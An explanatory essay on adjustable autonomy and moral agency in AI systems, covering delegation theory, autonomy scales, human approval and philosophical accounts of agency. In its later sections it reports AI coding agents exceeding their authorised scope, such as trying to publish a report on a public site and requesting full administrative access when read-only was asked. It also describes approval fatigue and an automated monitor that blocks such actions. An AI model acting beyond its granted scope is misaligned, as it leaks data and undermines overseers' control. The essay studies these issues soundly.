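# Adjustable autonomy and moral agency in artificial systems

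## What autonomy, agency and moral agency mean

Adjustable autonomy is the practice of changing, during use, how much a machine may do without a person deciding, approving or intervening. Engineers use "autonomy" narrowly, to mean that a machine works without anyone steering it. Philosophers use it to mean the self-government of persons, and some hold that only a being with that power can do right or wrong. People can easily confuse the two senses and assume that a machine allowed to do more alone is also closer to being a moral agent, which is something that can do right or wrong and, on most accounts, be responsible for it.

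A hospital might use a software agent to order drugs. The agent tracks the stock, estimates what the wards will need, and picks a supplier and a batch. The hospital can run it under three settings. Under setting 1, the agent proposes orders and a pharmacist places them. Under setting 2, the agent places orders itself unless the pharmacist objects within an hour. Under setting 3, it places orders without the pharmacist's involvement. Suppose that one week the agent picks the wrong batch, the order goes through, and a patient's treatment is late.

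Under all three settings, the software runs the same code on the same data and makes the same mistake. Only the pharmacist's part in the process differs. If the software was not a moral agent while the pharmacist placed the orders, could a change of setting have made it one? Many readers will immediately want to say no. But when the software places orders alone, it is natural to say that the software chose the batch, because no person did. A good answer has to explain what, if anything, is right about that description.

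### Three senses of "autonomy"

A machine is autonomous when it operates without real-time human input. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, which moves around the house and cleans without constant supervision. The word has the same meaning in "autonomous cars" and "autonomous weapons". This usage has caused enough trouble that Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, avoid it. They replaced "autonomy" with "independence" when restating a list of conditions for moral agency, because "autonomy" in this debate usually means only that no human is in direct control.

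Some philosophers complain that the engineering sense of autonomy confuses it with automaticity. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, traces the complaint to the Greek roots of the two words, since "autonomy" contains the word for law and "automaton" a word for movement. In the strict sense, an autonomous being sets the rules it acts on, whereas an automaton follows movements that someone else programmed. Spiegel thinks the boundary is fluid, because learning algorithms run far more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does. They do, but a system does not set its own rules merely because its makers cannot foresee its behaviour.

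Personal autonomy means governing oneself by values that are one's own and that one can examine and revise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into competency conditions and authenticity conditions. Competency conditions include rational thought, self-control and freedom from serious self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires that move a person be her own, which on many accounts means that she can reflect on them and endorse them. An addicted smoker, for example, may run the rest of her life well but be unable to govern her smoking. Nobody forces her to smoke, but she acts on a desire she wishes she did not have.

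Philosophers disagree about how to explain her failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes "coherentist" accounts, on which self-government requires only that a person's motives fit her own point of view, so an addict who has no objection to her addiction counts as self-governing. Rival accounts require reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons for acting and to act differently when those reasons are different. A standing objection to relying on a person's endorsement of her motives is that manipulation can shape her reflective judgments as easily as her first desires, and any further layer of endorsement could be manipulated too.

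The same literature separates autonomy from freedom. Freedom is roughly the ability to act without constraints, while autonomy concerns where the desires behind the act come from. When the hospital removes the pharmacist's veto, it removes a constraint on the software but does not change what the software aims at or whether it can question those aims. If the software gains anything that resembles a human good, it is therefore closer to freedom than to personal autonomy.

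The remaining sense comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, which defines autonomy of the will as the property by which the will "is a law to itself". A person acts on maxims, her own working principles, and Kant's test is whether she could also will her maxim as a law for everyone. In his example, one person thinks, "I ought not to lie, if I want to keep my good name", while another thinks that she ought not to lie even if no disgrace would follow. Both tell the truth, but the first person's rule depends on something else she wants. Kant called this heteronomy, a law that comes to the will from outside. The second person imposes the rule on herself, and it holds whatever she wants.

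Kant's sense of autonomy is narrower than personal autonomy, which people can show in any part of life, including a career or a taste in music. It also requires a grasp of the difference between right and wrong, which on some accounts a person can lack and still govern herself. Misselhorn points out that Kant would have denied machines moral agency in the strict sense, since they have neither a will nor inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. The pharmacy agent would therefore presumably not even count as heteronomous.

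None of this shows that a machine could never have autonomy in a demanding sense. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, separates systems to which people merely cede control, such as self-driving cars, from a machine that would form and revise a plan of life of its own. He begins from an analysis by the philosopher Margaret Boden, on which autonomy comes in degrees along three dimensions:

- how far a system's own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour;
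- how far those mechanisms arise from within the system and not from an external design;
- how far the system can reflect on its mechanisms and alter them.

Wheeler argues that machines can have some degree of autonomy on all of Boden's dimensions, though he thinks full autonomy requires more. The dimensions describe what a system is like inside and how it came to be that way, so they do not include a hospital's choice between settings.

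### Latitude and capacity

In the hospital case, it helps to distinguish latitude, which is what a system is permitted to do alone, from capacity, which is what it is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it. A trainee doctor who needs a signature for every prescription on Friday but none on Monday has gained latitude without learning any more medicine. Likewise, the pharmacy agent's three settings differ in latitude but not in capacity.

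Recent work on AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence, makes much the same distinction between autonomy and capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision that need not follow the agent's capability. The paper illustrates this with one agent and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and varies only the user's role. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent one rating for its technical capabilities and another for the autonomy that an organisation allows it. The capability rating informs the autonomy rating but does not determine it.

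In practice, ability and permission tend to rise together, because people prefer to give latitude to systems that can handle it. The research literature sometimes confuses the two. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard measure of autonomy. It describes an ability when it assigns "restricted autonomy" to a system that can perform a single automated task, but a permission when it holds that higher autonomy comes only with less frequent or weaker outside direction. When someone calls one system "more autonomous" than another, it helps to ask which of the two they mean.

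### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is something that acts, rather than merely undergoing or causing events. A council acts when it decides to close a road, while a landslide that blocks the road only causes the closure. Accounts differ on what acting requires. Spiegel contrasts the usual definition in computer science, under which an agent is anything that turns inputs from its surroundings into actions, with a philosophical tradition that requires intentions and goals that the agent has set for itself and thought over. The pharmacy agent easily meets the computer science definition but probably doesn't meet the philosophical one.

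Agents may be natural or artificial, depending on their origin rather than their abilities. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* counts people and dogs as natural agents because biological processes account for their existence, and calls an agent artificial only if someone manufactured it.

A moral agent is an agent that can do right or wrong and, on most accounts, can be held responsible for it. Not every agent is a moral agent. A dog that eats a patient's tablets has acted, but hardly anyone thinks it has committed a moral wrong. Misselhorn makes the same point with a chess program, which selects moves in pursuit of a goal and plays so much better than its programmers that they could not have chosen the moves for it. She concludes that the program is an agent, but it is not a moral agent because it evaluates only the state of the board.

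A moral patient is something that can be wronged. Infants and many animals are the usual examples of moral patients that are not moral agents. In the hospital example, the person whose treatment was late is a moral patient whether or not the software is a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe note that some ethical theories make moral agency the condition for moral consideration. They do not assume such a theory, and anyone who does must explain why it is wrong to hurt infants, who are not moral agents.

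### Causing harm, doing wrong and deserving blame

Moral responsibility here means being open to praise or blame for what one has done. People often use "responsible" in a weaker sense, and much of the argument about machines depends on the difference.

Suppose a burst pipe floods the hospital's drug store and delays a treatment. The pipe is responsible only in the sense that it caused the harm. Now suppose a pharmacist orders the wrong batch because the supplier misprinted its catalogue. We can attribute the wrong to her because she placed the order, but she has a good excuse and does not deserve blame. She would deserve blame if she had ordered the wrong batch because she could not be bothered to check.

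Participants in the debate about machines separate moral agency from responsibility in different ways. Michael and Susan Anderson hold that a machine could perform the morally correct action and justify it by citing a principle without being responsible for it. Behdadi and Munthe read this as leaving the machine with only causal responsibility, which they think gives up much of the usual meaning of moral agency. Ordinarily, to call someone a moral agent is to say at least that when she is the source of a wrongful act, she has done wrong. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who defend artificial moral agency, go further than the Andersons. They hold that one can rightly call an artificial agent a source of evil, though one should not blame it.

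In the hospital, the software's choice of batch helped cause the delay under every setting, even when the pharmacist placed the order. Whether the software did wrong is a separate question, and so is whether anyone could sensibly blame it. Changing the setting might change the answer to one of these questions but not the others.

### Machine ethics and the three positions

Machine ethics studies how to build moral standards into machines and whether to do so. The older ethics of technology studies how a technology such as nuclear power affects human life, without treating the technology as a moral agent. Machine ethics, as Misselhorn describes it, aims to design artificial moral agents, which are systems that identify the morally relevant features of a situation and act on them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, set out to build an ethics module for autonomous weapons that would,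 among other things, distinguish combatants from civilians. A comparable module for the pharmacy agent might rank orders by the harm that a late delivery would do. Engineers in this field need to know what a moral agent is to tell whether they have built one or only a useful tool. Misselhorn argues that machines can be moral agents in a functional sense, by processing moral information, but that they lack the consciousness and free will that responsibility requires.

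The debate has three main positions. The standard view is that moral agency requires rationality, free choice or autonomy, and usually consciousness. The functionalist view is that it depends on observable behaviour and organisation rather than inner experience. Behdadi and Munthe propose a normative approach, which focuses on how far people should include artificial entities in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible, and sets aside whether those entities meet the conditions for it.

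## How autonomy is granted and adjusted in machines

Each of the pharmacy agent's settings divides the work of ordering differently between the agent and the pharmacist. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) describes a level of autonomy as such a division between manual and automatic operations. The hospital could let the agent choose the supplier, let it decide when to reorder, or stop checking its orders, and it could make any one of these changes without the others.

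### Delegating a task

One way to sort out these differences is to start from delegation. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi describe a client who delegates a task to a contractor. They define a task as a pair (α, g), where α is an action and g is its goal, the state of the world the action should bring about. Delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and delegating a goal also delegates at least one action that would achieve it, even if the client doesn't know which.

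The hospital could tell the agent to send a particular order to a particular supplier. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this closed delegation, because the client specifies the task completely and the contractor only carries it out. The hospital could instead tell the agent to keep ward 6 stocked with antibiotics until Friday. This is open delegation, in which the client names a result, or describes the action only in outline, and the contractor works out the rest. Many delegations fall between the two. A client can also leave the timing open by telling the contractor to reorder "if necessary" without saying when that is.

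A client may leave a task open to save effort or because it lacks the skill to specify it. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress a different reason, that the client often cannot know enough in advance. For example, nobody at a hospital knows on Monday which supplier will have stock on Thursday, so the hospital has to let whoever places Thursday's order find out and choose. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the contractor's share of these decisions its discretion.

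The hospital must also decide who checks the agent's orders. It can have the agent check them itself, give the job to a stock clerk, keep it for the pharmacist, or let the orders go unchecked. In the model, a contractor's autonomy increases as the task becomes more open, as the client gives up more of the checking or passes it to the contractor, and as the client delegates more decisions.

The pharmacy agent's task is about equally open under all three settings, since the agent always estimates what the wards need and picks a supplier and a batch. The settings differ in whether the pharmacist checks that choice before it takes effect, and in who makes the final decision. The hospital could also reduce the agent's autonomy without changing the settings, by giving it a short list of approved suppliers.

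Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish three kinds of autonomy in a contractor, the agent to which a client delegates a task. With executive autonomy, the contractor carries out a plan that the client has fixed. With planning autonomy, it chooses its own plan for reaching the client's goal. With goal autonomy, it can have or find its own goals. They leave goal autonomy out of their account of delegation, although it is the closest of the three to personal autonomy. It still falls short of personal autonomy because a system could have its own goals without being able to examine or revise them.

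Delegation does not require a contractor with a mind either. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, the client relies on something it expects to happen anyway. A pharmacist who notices that a supplier's system tops up the saline every Monday might stop ordering it herself. Strict delegation requires an agreement that both parties know about and in which the contractor commits to the task. The model describes such agreements in terms of beliefs, goals and commitments, but a client can weakly delegate to something that has none of these. A hospital's reliance on software to do a job is therefore no evidence that the software understands the job.

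### Doing more, or something else, than the client asked

A contractor that can plan may see a better way to meet the client's needs than the one the client asked for. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify the contractor's actions by how far they depart from the request. Suppose the pharmacist asks the agent to order forty boxes of an antibiotic from supplier X.

| Kind of help | What the contractor does | In the pharmacy |
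|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client delegated | Orders the forty boxes from X |
| Overhelp | More than the client delegated, without changing the client's plan | Orders the boxes from X, and the syringes that the ward will need with them |
| Critical help | Achieves the result by a different plan or action | Orders the boxes from Y, because X cannot deliver in time |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and also does more | Orders the boxes from Y, and the syringes |
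| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest that the client overlooked, in place of the task | Orders a different drug, because the manufacturer has recalled the antibiotic |

Most clients would be glad of some departure from their instructions. A human assistant who was told to order from X, and did so knowing that X could not deliver, would be a poor assistant. But Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a contractor that is better at solving problems also obeys less quickly and passively, and its behaviour is more likely to differ from what the client delegated.

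They call the resulting disputes collaborative conflicts, because the contractor is trying to help. Some arise because the help goes wrong, as when the ward has already ordered the syringes or the pharmacist knows that supplier Y's deliveries are unreliable. Others arise because the contractor has overstepped its role. The pharmacist could object to even an excellent substitute drug on the grounds that substitutions are not the agent's to make. Better software might prevent the duplicate syringes, but making better choices would not resolve the complaint about substitutions, which concerns the agent's latitude.

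### Adjustment from both sides

The contractor can adjust its autonomy as well as the client. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, call adjustment bilateral, because either party can make it, and bidirectional, because it can reduce autonomy as well as increase it. With the pharmacy agent, this gives four cases:

- After three months without a mistake, the hospital moves the agent from setting 2 to setting 3.
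- After the agent picks a wrong batch, the hospital moves it back to setting 1.
- Under setting 3, the agent meets a rise in demand unlike anything in its records, and refers the order to the pharmacist.
- Under setting 2, the agent places an urgent order without waiting for the pharmacist's hour to pass.

If the hospital has said that urgent orders may skip the wait, the agent in the last case is using an exception. If not, it is taking more latitude than the hospital granted, however helpful the result. Whether that has any moral weight depends on what sort of agent it is.

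Falcone and Castelfranchi explain these adjustments in terms of trust. The client changes the terms when it begins to seriously doubt the contractor. The contractor changes them when it has more or less confidence in itself or the circumstances than the client does. Trust can also differ between parts of a task. A hospital that trusts the agent's forecasts but not its choice of supplier can delegate the forecasts and choose the supplier itself.

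Engineers can give a plain meaning to a machine contractor's "confidence in itself". Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, worked with a robot that learns how far to trust its own ability to perceive and model a user. They designed an experiment to show that such a robot could keep users satisfied even as these abilities steadily worsened.

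Systems built on language models use simpler methods. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish a checkpoint, where the system always pauses for a person at a fixed step, from escalation, where it pauses for a person only when it assesses that one is needed. In one of their examples, a public organisation's agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert approve every email. As the sorting became more accurate, they dropped that checkpoint and used escalation instead, so the agent sends a document to an expert only if its confidence falls below a threshold.

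An agent narrows its own latitude when it escalates a decision. In this system, it decides whether to escalate by comparing a number with a threshold that its designers defined. Designers can therefore let an agent adjust its own latitude without giving it any view about how much it ought to have.

### Dimensions and levels

In 2004, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues described autonomy as having several dimensions, two of them basic. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) explains these two as self-sufficiency, how far a system can take care of itself, and self-directedness, how free it is from outside constraints. Bradshaw calls the first descriptive and the second prescriptive. For a machine with a given task, they correspond closely to capacity and latitude. *Coactive Design* illustrates the difference with the history of drones. Engineers first had to make a drone that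 could fly stably and follow a route. Once it could, they had to decide what to let it do alone.

Johnson and colleagues use "adjustable autonomy" to mean changing a machine's self-directedness. They add that both dimensions of autonomy need to be measured for each task, since a robot may navigate well without help in an office but nowhere else. Sanchis makes a similar point about software. He built a program that moves between computers on a network and collects the names of logged-in users. He considered it autonomous in its movement, because it could choose and change how it moved, but not in its perception, because it had only one way of perceiving the computers it visited.

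Many engineers have nevertheless preferred a single scale. The best known goes back to a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. Goodrich and Schultz, in their survey of human-robot interaction, present a version with ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
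6. It acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if she asks.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to tell her.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Setting 1 of the pharmacy agent is at level 4, since the agent proposes an order and the pharmacist places it. Setting 2, which allows an hour for objections, is at level 6. Setting 3 could be at any level from 7 to 10, depending on what the pharmacist is told afterwards. The scale thus measures how much of the choosing the computer does at the lower levels and how well informed people are at the upper ones.

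Goodrich and Schultz report a more serious objection from Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman. A job consists of subtasks, so a single level for the whole job is an average over them. Suppose one hospital's agent counts stock at level 10, forecasts demand at level 9, recommends a supplier at level 4 and has no part in payments (level 1). Its average is 6, the same as that of another hospital's agent that does all four subtasks at level 6. But the second agent can spend money unless somebody stops it in time, while the first cannot spend any.

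Agency has the same problem, and *Defining AI Agents* divides it into five dimensions, including autonomy. For autonomy alone, Castelfranchi listed eleven things a system can depend on others for, including information, know-how, planning, monitoring and skill. A list this long is more accurate than a scale but harder to use. For most purposes, it is probably enough to give a level of autonomy for each subtask that could do serious harm.

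Johnson and colleagues object that such scales are crude and that, by running from full human control to full independence, they suggest that progress means needing people less. Yet people and machines often work together, which takes abilities that working alone does not. For the pharmacist to use her hour well, the agent must be able to show her what it has ordered and why, and to accept a correction. An agent designed only for setting 3 may be unable to do either, which would make it hard for the hospital to move it back to a lower setting.

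### When to act and when to ask

Someone still has to choose the level of autonomy. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed in 1999 that software should act on its own only when the expected value of doing so is higher than that of asking the user or doing nothing.

The pharmacy agent can serve as an example, with invented figures. Let p be the probability that the agent's order is right. A right order is worth 10 to the hospital and a wrong one is worth −90. Asking the pharmacist takes time worth 2 and always prevents the error.

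If the agent acts alone, the expected value is 10p − 90(1 − p). If it asks, the expected value is 10p − 2, because the pharmacist lets a correct order through and stops a wrong one, and the hospital pays for her time either way. The 10p term is the same in both cases, so acting alone is better when 90(1 − p) is less than 2, or when p is greater than about 0.978.

| Probability that the order is right | Value of acting alone | Value of asking first |
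|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 7.9 |

The accuracy threshold for acting alone depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of asking. If a wrong order costs 900 because the drug is an essential antidote, the threshold rises to about 0.998. If a mistake costs 90 but the pharmacist is so busy that asking costs 5, the threshold falls to about 0.944. An agent that is right 98.5% of the time should order alone when mistakes cost 90 and ask first when they cost 900, so the right level of autonomy depends on the drug as well as the agent's abilities.

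The rule also needs an accurate estimate of p. If the agent estimates its chance of being right at 99%, but only 95% of such orders are right, it will act alone when it should have asked, and the hospital will lose 2.5 per order on average.

The assumption that asking always prevents the error is the least realistic part of the example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that bears on that assumption. Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing and running software, has a manual mode in which it asks the user's permission before actions such as running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about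 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more other requests.

If the pharmacist caught errors at the testers' overall rate, asking at p = 0.95 would be worth about 3.6 instead of 7.5, and acting alone, at 5.0, would become the better choice. The agent would then merit more latitude without having improved, only because the supervision had become nearly worthless, and a sensible hospital would look at the supervision first. One remedy is for the agent to ask less often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests in a row stop paying close attention. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. The gap suggests that people take a few large questions more seriously than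 many small ones, though users may simply find more to dislike in plans.

Another remedy is to have a different machine do the checking, an option included in Falcone and Castelfranchi's model. Claude Code's "auto mode" passes each action through a separate program meant to block dangerous ones. It blocked 89% of the commands from the experiment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its own product. But the fall over the course of a session fits what one would expect of tired reviewers.

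### Levels for today's AI agents

Recent scales for AI agents focus on the person's part in the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role. The last column of the table shows how their example, the request about the economic impact of generative AI, is handled at each level.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | How the request goes |
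|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The user searches for reports, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent reads and summarises reports while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction but cannot take over | The agent plans the research and asks which areas to explore further |
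| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and approves important actions | The agent asks for passwords and confirms the format of the report |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent delivers a finished report |

Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design decision, and their levels fit this claim, since a strong agent can work at level 1 and a weak one can work at level 5 if its task is simple enough. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely enough to cover machines. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

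Their proposed test of autonomy fits the claim less well. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it does not succeed often enough, a user gives it gradually more help until it does, and the amount of help determines its level. How much help an agent needs depends heavily on how capable it is. A strong agent whose designers want it to consult the user could pass the first round alone and be rated level 5. The test is useful for deciding how much latitude an agent could handle, but it does not measure how much its designers have given it.

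Levels from different scales are also hard to compare. A machine that acts only with a person's approval is at level 5 of 10 on Sheridan's scale but level 4 of 5 on the scale of roles. Setting 2 of the pharmacy agent has no obvious place among the five roles, because the pharmacist doesn't have to approve anything but can do more than switch the agent off.

Safin and Balta adapt these levels and add a second five-level scale for what they call agency. They mean what a system can perceive and affect through its tools and data, which is much narrower than the philosophical sense of the word. At level 1 the system can only reason about material that someone gives it. At level 2 it can use safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources but not change anything. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. At level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo,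 such as payments or final submissions.

Designers can choose a level on each scale, but Safin and Balta argue that some combinations are much safer than others. The more a system does without people, the fewer chances people have to correct its mistakes, so its reach should shrink as its autonomy grows. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run almost unattended because it cannot alter official records. An agent that updates official records can be just as practical if a person triggers every step. Safin and Balta consider an agent with both wide reach and high autonomy the most valuable kind in theory and the hardest to deploy. They only sketch these trade-offs and leave measuring them to later work.

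The decision rule supports the same conclusion, because a mistake costs less when the action is easy to undo. If the hospital could cancel a wrong order at a total cost of 10 instead of 90, the pharmacy agent should act alone whenever p is above 0.8. Safin and Balta recommend "write staging", where the agent's changes stay in a draft until someone or something confirms them. The hour's wait under setting 2 works similarly, except that the order takes effect if the pharmacist does nothing.

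They also recommend "tool fencing", which builds limits into the agent's tools. A hospital could instruct its agent never to spend more than £5,000 on an order. The agent might still try, but the attempt will fail if the ordering system rejects anything above £5,000. Unlike an instruction, which limits only the agent's latitude, a fence also limits what the agent can do in that job.

### Autonomy granted and autonomy exercised

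There is some evidence about how much latitude people give AI agents, mostly from Anthropic's records of its own product, Claude Code. Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work it does before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

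Users also grant more autonomy as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which summarises the same research, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong, or roughly from setting 1 to setting 2.

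Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that some users may only have been changing Claude Code's default, which was to ask about every action, to suit preferences they already had. People who like working with the agent are also more likely to reach 750 sessions. Others may skip permission requests for convenience rather than out of trust. Anthropic later found that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips these requests altogether.

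In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, though users could still choose another mode. So a developer can change the autonomy of many agents at once, even if their users have not come to trust them more.

The February study concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people grant them. It compared its records with a then-current estimate that a Claude model could complete tasks that would take a person about five hours. The comparison is loose because the five hours measure a task's difficulty rather than the model's running time, which may be short. The gap also need not be a mistake. Under the decision rule, people should keep supervising an agent that would usually succeed alone when errors would do serious harm and asking a person takes little effort.

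An agent can also use more or less autonomy than people have granted it. Claude Code, for example, uses less when it stops to ask a question that the user did not require. In 2026, developers reported agents using more by acting outside their authorised scope.

Some cases that Anthropic describes look like Falcone and Castelfranchi's critical help gone wrong. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website. It was still trying to make the report available, but in a way that nobody had authorised and that would have leaked the contents. In another case, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions.

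Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are not typical, so these are not rates for ordinary use. But they show that having a person approve each step does not guarantee that an agent stays within its task. A hospital that wants to know how autonomous its pharmacy agent is should therefore check the order log as well as the autonomy setting.

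## What makes something an agent, natural or artificial

The hospital's order log records everything the pharmacy agent did, but it can't show whether the software acted in the sense that a pharmacist acts when she places an order. That depends on what an agent is, and philosophers define agents very differently. Some look for reasons that cause the behaviour, some ask how best to predict it, and some ask whether the system keeps itself in existence. These approaches lead to different conclusions even about whether bacteria and dogs are agents.

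### Acting for a reason

Donald Davidson set out the causal account in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". On his account, a person acts when she does something intentionally, for a reason that causes her to do it. The reason is a pair of mental states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes as a belief and a desire or other "pro-attitude". Suppose the pharmacist wants ward 6 to have antibiotics and believes that pressing a button will order them. If she presses the button because of this belief and desire, they cause her action and justify it from her point of view.

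A person can do one thing intentionally and another unintentionally with the same movement. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of course notes, discusses someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He had a belief and a desire about the light but none about the burglar. Likewise, the pharmacist misled by a misprinted catalogue intentionally orders a batch, but doesn't intentionally order the wrong one.

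The belief and desire must also cause the behaviour in the right way. Suppose a pharmacist wants to be rid of an unreliable supplier and believes that deleting its record would do it. The idea makes her so nervous that her hand slips and she deletes the record. Her belief and desire caused the deletion, but it was an accident. It is hard to say in general what the right way is.

The causal account has no separate requirement of autonomy. Its closest requirement is that an action must come from the agent's own beliefs and desires. This is weaker than personal autonomy, because the agent doesn't have to examine or endorse those beliefs and desires. An addicted smoker acts intentionally when she lights a cigarette, even if she wishes she didn't want to smoke.

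Whether something is an agent therefore depends largely on whether it can have beliefs and desires. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) takes the account to exclude both animals and artefacts. He argues that an agent's mental states must be about the world in a way that arises from the agent itself. A map represents a city only because people made it to do so, and Longin thinks the same is true of the representations in AI systems.

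Under other theories of mind, more systems qualify as agents. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe a tradition that treats thinking as drawing inferences from representations of the world. A language model can infer from a forecast of rain that someone should take an umbrella, so on this view it is hard to deny that the model is an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the view, but it shows that the dispute is over which states count as beliefs and desires. The pharmacy agent acts for reasons only if its record of low stock is a belief and its target for stock is a desire.

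### Predicting behaviour from goals

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance avoids this dispute. Taking the stance towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will act sensibly in light of them. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses this idea to define a minimal kind of goal-directedness. A system has a goal in this sense if ascribing the goal helps people to predict, understand or control its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it.

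A chess player who assumes that the computer wants to capture her queen will predict its moves better than one who tries to trace its code. Dung argues that ascribing a goal to a pocket calculator adds nothing, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining.

A thermostat is a harder case because it maintains a state, and one could say that it wants the room at 19 degrees and believes the room is colder. But anyone who knows that it turns the heating on below 19 degrees can predict its behaviour just as well. No such simple rule describes what the pharmacy agent does. Someone who knows only that its goal is to keep the wards supplied can still predict that it will turn to supplier Y when supplier X runs out.

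In response to the worry that the stance makes agency a matter of the observer's convenience, Dung argues that the patterns in behaviour are objective, even though people need the stance to see them. However, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), consider behaviour much weaker evidence of agency than a study of how the system is organised.

The stance also requires very little autonomy, since it doesn't matter who gave a system its goals, or much whether the system carries out its own choices. From the pharmacy agent's goal of keeping the wards supplied, we can predict its proposals under setting 1 and its orders under setting 3 equally well.

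### Keeping oneself in existence

Barandiaran and his co-authors derive three conditions for agency from what most definitions share: an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment.

- **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its environment, without needing an observer to do so. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.
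- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates this activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by them.

A system can meet two of the conditions and still not be acting. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets its needs, but the mother is the one acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they serve no goal or norm of hers.

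Interactional asymmetry is the hardest condition to make precise. One could say that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. One could instead measure which side has more influence on the other, but a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way, and gravity dominates both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues propose a weaker condition, which they write as follows:

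dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each influence how the other changes. The third equation breaks this symmetry because the system itself changes one or more of the conditions, p, during some period T. The diver uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling freely. Gravity causes the fall, but she changed the conditions under which it acts on her.

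A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its chemical reactions produce its parts and its membrane, and each reaction depends on others to continue. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what they do to this network of reactions. By swimming towards sugar, the bacterium helps keep the network going.

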